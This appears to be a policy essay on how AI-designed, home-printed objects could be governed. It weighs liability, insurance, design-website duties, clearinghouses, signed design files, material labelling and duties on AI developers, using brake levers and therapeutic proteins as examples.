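The AI company is strictly liable under the directive if its system was defective and the defect caused the injury. One bad clamp is weak evidence of a defect, since even a good design tool will sometimes make a mistake. The rider's case would be much stronger if the same system had made the same mistake in 50 other designs.

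Shared errors are also the strongest case for holding the AI developer liable. The shop can't examine the model, and the neighbour may not know what to look for, while the developer can correct the mistake once for every future user. In a case like this, Varian would put the cost on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. But if the developer also had to pay for every bad print and every misuse, it might refuse to design clamps, much as the hobbyist in the earlier example stopped sharing files.

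## How could AI-designed objects be governed?

A government can make people pay for the harm they cause, or it can set safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four questions:

- Who knows more about the risk, the regulator or the people creating it? If those people know more, liability lets them choose the right precautions themselves.
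- Can they pay for all the harm they might cause? If not, liability gives them too little reason to take care, and regulation has the advantage.
- Would anyone sue them? Regulation also has the advantage if they would probably escape a lawsuit.
- What does each system cost to run?

Liability works fairly well for a print farm, which knows its machines, has some money and is easy to find. It works badly for hobbyists because many can't pay for a serious injury, some are anonymous, and those who got a design from an AI may know almost nothing about its weaknesses.

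These are reasons to regulate home production, but enforcement would be very expensive. If an inspector's visit cost $100, visiting the owners of the 5 million printers that China exported in 2025 would cost $500 million. The Regulatory Review's *3D Printers Bring Regulation into the Living Room* describes two scholars' similar doubts about enforcing workplace safety law against people who print goods for sale at home. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) points out that a regulator has to check people's behaviour whether or not they cause harm, while a court applying negligence examines only those who have had an accident. If one home-made part in 10,000 injures someone, negligence would be much cheaper to enforce than regulation.

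Most proposals put duties on a company that deals with many makers at once, such as an insurer, a website or an AI developer. These duties can exist alongside liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that combining liability with regulation is often best, because regulators don't know enough and the people responsible for harm can't always pay for it.

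| Option | Who would pay for testing | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Sellers, if their insurers ask for tests | Yes, on an online marketplace |
| Compensation fund | Nobody, since the fund only pays victims | For vaccines, but not for printed goods |
| Duties on design websites | Websites, and indirectly their users | The EU requires removal of designs known to be harmful; a duty to test exists only on paper |
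| Clearinghouse for tested designs | Buyers of the files, or taxpayers | A free public version in 2020; a commercial version exists only on paper |
| Signed design files | Designers who want people to trust their files | In parts, but not as a complete system |
| Controls on machines and materials | Buyers, through higher prices | DNA screening is in use; gun-blocking printers are law in two states but not yet required |
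| Duties on AI developers | Developers and their customers | Some safeguards are voluntary; a duty to test designs exists only on paper |
| Immunity for makers | Nobody | Only on paper, though US websites already have some protection |

### Insurance and compensation funds

Amazon requires sellers whose sales exceed $10,000 in a month to get liability insurance of at least $1 million per incident within 30 days. According to Assureful's *Do you need insurance to sell on Amazon*, sellers in some categories with extra safety requirements have needed this cover since 2 November 2026, however little they sell. Assureful sells these policies, so it has an interest in telling people they need one.

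Insurance can lead sellers to test their products when testing is worth the cost. Suppose a firm sells 10,000 replacement brake levers for bicycles, and each untested lever causes $10 of expected harm. An insurer would have to charge more than $100,000. If a $50,000 laboratory test removed nearly all of the risk, the insurer could charge much less to a firm that showed it the report, and the firm would save money by testing. A firm selling 1,000 levers would pay a little over $10,000 for insurance and skip the test, which is the right result because the test would cost more than the harm it prevented.

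An insurance requirement might make very small sellers stop selling. Assureful advertises policies from $26 a month, or $312 a year. The neighbour in the earlier example earned $450 from 30 handlebar clamps, so the cheapest policy would leave him $138 before he paid for plastic. It might be good if this stopped him from selling safety-critical parts, but the same rule would be absurd for someone who sells a few plant pots. Insurance also does nothing about people who print for themselves, and a hobbyist who had to insure a free design would probably stop sharing it.

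A compensation fund would pay victims when the person responsible has no money. The United States has one for people injured by vaccines. Weinberg, in *immunity for maker technologies*, doubts that makers could easily set up a similar fund, because nobody knows how many claims to expect. A levy of $2 on each of 5 million printers would raise $10 million, enough to fully compensate 100 people who each lost $100,000. If there were 1,000 such people, the fund would cover a tenth of each person's losses.

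A levy like this also gives nobody a reason to test, since a careless owner pays the same $2 as a careful one. The fund could try to recover its money from whoever caused the injury, but that would work only if the person had assets. The EU's new liability directive allows national compensation schemes, and a country could start with a small pilot to find out how many injuries there are.

### Duties on design websites

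A website's operator can see which designs are becoming popular and contact people who downloaded them while logged in. In *Manufacturing Consumer Protection for 3-D Printed Products*, Nielson mostly favours industry self-regulation, but she suggests in a footnote that policymakers could ask Thingiverse, a large design-sharing site, to keep designers identifiable or to test files before posting them.

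A site that hosts designs could identify designers at little cost by verifying an email address and keeping it private unless a court asked for it. This would help an injured person find the designer and help the site's operator pass on reports of broken parts. It would also discourage some designers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, so it makes most sense for objects that can seriously hurt someone.

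Testing every file before posting it would cost far too much, so a better rule would require testing only once a potentially dangerous design became popular. If each copy of the brake lever carries $10 of expected harm, the design is worth testing once more than 5,000 copies are made. If one download in ten leads to a finished lever, the site should test it at about 50,000 downloads.

Few designs would reach that number. In the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of COVID-19 designs, a strap that takes the pressure of a mask off the ears had 19,819 downloads by June 2020, the most of any design the FDA listed. The rule would therefore be affordable, but it would leave most designs untested. Designers could also avoid the rule by accident. Twenty slightly different levers with 3,000 copies each would put 60,000 levers on the road, but none of the designs would need a test. To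 prevent this, the operator would have to count closely related designs together.

Operators have little reason to do any of this voluntarily. Heine and Li argue in *What Shall we do with the Drunken Sailor?* that websites don't gather information about product risks because they have no contracts with the people who use the products. Heine and Li call for research into whether the law should treat these sites as more than intermediaries.

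A site with strict rules may also drive some users elsewhere. Nielson reports that after Thingiverse banned weapon designs, the files were largely available only on Pirate Bay and similar sites. This is a serious problem for gun control but a smaller one for accident prevention, because someone who wants a brake lever has no particular reason to avoid a site that tests them.

### A clearinghouse for tested designs

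In *The Effects of In-home 3D Printing on Product Liability Law*, Harris (2015) proposes a clearinghouse that would check designs, sell the approved files and accept responsibility if an object printed from one hurt somebody. It would buy insurance and include the cost in the price of each file. People could still download free designs elsewhere at their own risk.

If 10,000 people bought the brake lever file, a $50,000 test would cost $5 per buyer. If a tested lever still caused $1 of expected harm, insurance would add a little over $1, so the file might sell for $7 or $8. Buyers could share copies, but the clearinghouse could limit compensation to levers made by registered buyers. A free copy would be worth less than a paid one, which would reduce free riding. Makers who cause no harm could ignore the clearinghouse and lose nothing.

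The main difficulty is that the clearinghouse would guarantee a file that strangers print. Harris gives the example of a home-printed screw that breaks and makes a kitchen table collapse. It may be impossible to tell whether the design, the plastic or the printer was at fault, and she accepts that a clearinghouse wouldn't solve this. The clearinghouse could limit compensation to objects made with certain printers and plastics, but it would then have to find out what the buyer had used.

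The closest thing anyone has tried is the NIH's review scheme, in which taxpayers paid for the tests and the files were free. By 3 August 2020 the NIH had published 685 designs, and reviewers had cleared 33 of them for clinical use. The scheme didn't include Harris's guarantee. In a talk about the scheme, McCarthy (2021) warned that people should not consider the reviewed designs "Approved" by the government bodies involved. The scheme shows that public reviewers can find some good designs among hundreds, but not that a company could profitably insure them.

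Either kind of clearinghouse would be much less useful for custom designs, because no single file would have 10,000 buyers. It could still sell a tested template that people adjust.

### Signed design files

Design files could carry a record of how to make the object safely and who checked it. The record for a brake lever might include:

- the exact version of the design, and which AI system produced it
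- the load the lever has to bear, and the results of any tests
- the plastic, with its measured softening temperature
- the printers and settings that produced the tested copies
- the name of whoever ran the tests

The tester would then add a digital signature, a code computed from the file with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one character of the file.

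The medical designs from 2020 show why this would help. Mack and colleagues examined 520 face shields, masks and ear straps from the NIH collection. Three-quarters of the entries didn't list the software used to prepare the file for printing, and only 44 included rigorous test results. Universities and hospitals were more likely to supply results, probably because testing needs equipment that most hobbyists don't have.

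One popular mask in the collection was designed to be printed on an industrial printer in nylon, which can be sanitized. Someone then released a version for home printers and ordinary plastics, which changed how porous the mask was and made it harder to disinfect. If the original file had been signed, the new version would have lost that signature, and anyone comparing the two records would have noticed the change of plastic.

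The nearest existing equivalent is the NIH's highest rating, which applied only to copies made with the specified printer and material. But the rating was shown on a web page, so it could easily get separated from the file.

Filling in a record takes a hobbyist a few minutes, and a hobbyist who has done no tests can say so there. The bigger risk is that people will trust a signature too much. A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be wrong. The vendor of the elbow in the Cozy aircraft could have signed a statement that it would withstand 105°C. A laboratory's signature deserves more trust, because a laboratory has a reputation to lose.

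### Why accidents and misuse need different controls

Safety information helps people who might have an accident because they want the object to be safe. If 90 percent of people who print a brake lever follow a warning to use a stronger plastic, the warning could prevent up to 90 percent of the accidents that the weaker plastic would cause. A request not to print guns might also persuade 90 percent of people, but most of them weren't going to shoot anyone.

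Liability has the same limitation, because damages won't deter someone who is planning a murder and already risks life in prison. Controls on misuse have to work against people who don't cooperate, which usually means finding a chokepoint and checking everyone there. Most of the burden falls on harmless users, so these controls make sense only for things that could do great harm.

Controls on machines are more useful against misuse than against accidents. A DNA company can refuse an order that contains a dangerous sequence, but a home printer cannot reliably detect how much weight a piece of plastic will have to carry. Everytown wants schools, libraries and community workshops to block gun parts on their printers. This is easier than blocking them at home because staff can check a blocked print and correct mistakes.

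For preventing accidents, rules on materials are cheaper and less intrusive than inspecting what people print. A government could require plastic manufacturers to label every spool with its measured softening temperature, and check a few spools each year. If the test cost $1,000 for each batch of 10,000 spools, it would add 10 cents to the price of a spool.

### Duties on AI developers

In another post, about product liability, Weinberg describes a gap in testing. In traditional manufacturing, the designer and the factory both know what a product is for and can plan tests for that use. A printing service often receives a file without knowing its purpose, so it checks that the part matches the file but not that the part will do its job.

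An AI developer may be better placed to make designs safer, because users normally tell the AI what they want the object to do. Someone who asks for a brake lever has revealed that the part is safety-critical. The AI could then add extra material, list suitable plastics and recommend a test before anyone sells the lever. These steps would place very little burden on honest users.

A law could go further and require developers to test a sample of their AI's designs, much as regulators certify a factory's process. Suppose a developer takes 300 of its AI's designs for load-bearing parts, makes one part from each, and loads it until it breaks, at a cost of $500 per part. If every part is strong enough, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such designs are too weak. The tests cost $150,000, or 15 cents per design if the AI designs a million such parts.

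Sampling would spread the cost of testing over many custom designs, but it would still allow up to 10,000 weak parts in a million, which is far too many for brake levers. Each new version of the AI would also need its own tests. Sampling would be most useful for finding mistakes that an AI repeats.

Developers could instead have to simulate every safety-critical design, but at $20 each, simulations wouldn't yet be worthwhile for one-off levers.

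Refusing hazardous requests is mainly a defence against misuse. It could block many harmless users, as the tests of image-to-3D models showed, and people can run openly released models without the developer's filters. Refusal makes the most sense where the danger is extreme and few people have a legitimate need, as with requests to design a more dangerous virus. A developer that refused to design any brake part would protect itself from lawsuits, but some of its users would make their own brake levers without any engineering advice.

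### The case for light rules

In *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement*, Thierer (2016) argues that the makers of tools such as robots and 3D printers shouldn't be liable for everything other people do with them. He wants them to have legal protection similar to what websites get from Section 230, a US law he credits with much of the internet's success.

Cheap production at home has benefits. The Regulatory Review describes how Amos Dudley, a student, printed his own braces on a university printer for a fraction of the thousands of dollars his dentist would have charged. Volunteers print prosthetic hands for children, and Nielson notes that many printer owners replace broken parts of household appliances. Requiring a $50,000 test would make nearly all of this impossible.

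There is also an economic argument for limiting lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show that when courts make mistakes, the risk of being sued can discourage activities that benefit society more than the people doing them. Sharing a free design is a good example. They propose setting safety standards in advance and reducing or removing liability for those who comply.

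Weinberg was sceptical of immunity, even though he worked for a 3D printing platform and admitted that it would benefit him professionally, at least in the short term. Liability can push an industry towards safer products, and a blanket exemption would remove that pressure. He also thought existing law could often take account of changes made by users. In his view, 3D printing should get special treatment only if there is evidence of a problem specific to it.

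The scarcity of known lawsuits supports him. If almost nobody has sued a hobbyist over a printed part, liability probably isn't stopping many people from sharing, although fear of it may stop some. Immunity would also do the most damage where liability works best, as with print farms and large websites. They can afford tests and insurance, but would have less reason to pay for them if the law protected them from claims.

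A narrower protection would be easier to justify. Someone who gave a design away could be immune from claims if they filled in an honest record, passed on reports of failures and didn't hide any dangers. Companies that make money from the design would still be liable. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act divides responsibility for software in a similar way, with heavy duties for manufacturers and none for unpaid volunteers.

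Rules can also be lighter when the person making the object is the one at risk. Dudley accepted the risk to his own teeth. If he had sold braces to 500 classmates, they would have needed more protection, because they couldn't have judged his work.

### A bracket, a brake lever and a protein

The right combination of controls depends on how much harm the object could do. The first four rows of the table use invented figures.

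| | Shelf bracket | Bicycle brake lever | Therapeutic protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an untested copy causes harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 patients |
| Cost of that harm | $1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Cost of testing the design | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Testing is worthwhile above | 5 million copies | 5,000 copies | 1,000 patients |
| Insurance | Optional | Compulsory for sellers | Compulsory, alongside official approval |
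| Design website | Pass on reports of failures | Identify the designer and test popular designs | Restrict only dangerous sequences |
| Clearinghouse | Not worth the cost | Useful for popular designs and templates | The medicines regulator already does this job |
| Signed file | Optional | Load, plastic, printer and test results | Full manufacturing record |
| Machines and materials | Accurate labels on plastic | Accurate labels on plastic | DNA screening and licensed production |
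| AI developer | Design it freely | Add a safety margin and recommend tests | Check for hazards and refuse dangerous requests |
| Immunity for free designs | Yes | Yes, with an honest record | No |

The shelf bracket needs hardly any regulation. If it breaks, some books might fall on someone's foot, and requiring a test would cost far more than the injuries. People can also make it safer for a few cents by adding plastic. A bracket above a child's bed is more like the brake lever, so an AI should ask where the shelf will go.

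The brake lever is the hardest of the three to regulate because people can make one at home in an afternoon, and if it fails it can kill someone, possibly a pedestrian who never chose to rely on it. Compulsory insurance would work fairly well for people who sell levers, and a clearinghouse would do the same for those who want a popular design. Neither would cover a cyclist who prints a single custom lever. That cyclist's best protection is probably good advice from the AI, a strong template and an accurate label on the plastic. None of these can guarantee that the lever will hold, and a ban on home-made levers would be almost impossible to enforce.

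Most of Shavell's questions favour strict regulation of the protein. A patient can't judge whether it is safe, and may struggle to prove in court that the protein, rather than the disease, caused their symptoms. A small developer couldn't compensate hundreds of injured patients, and a regulator has specialists who understand the risks. Regulation is expensive, but there are far fewer drug developers to regulate than printer owners. A trial also shows whether the medicine works, so it can be worth running for fewer than 1,000 patients.

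The protein is also the only one of the three for which misuse is a major concern. Clinical trials protect patients from bad medicines, but someone who wanted to make a toxin would never apply for one. So even a country with an excellent medicines regulator needs DNA companies that check orders and AI systems that refuse to help design toxins.
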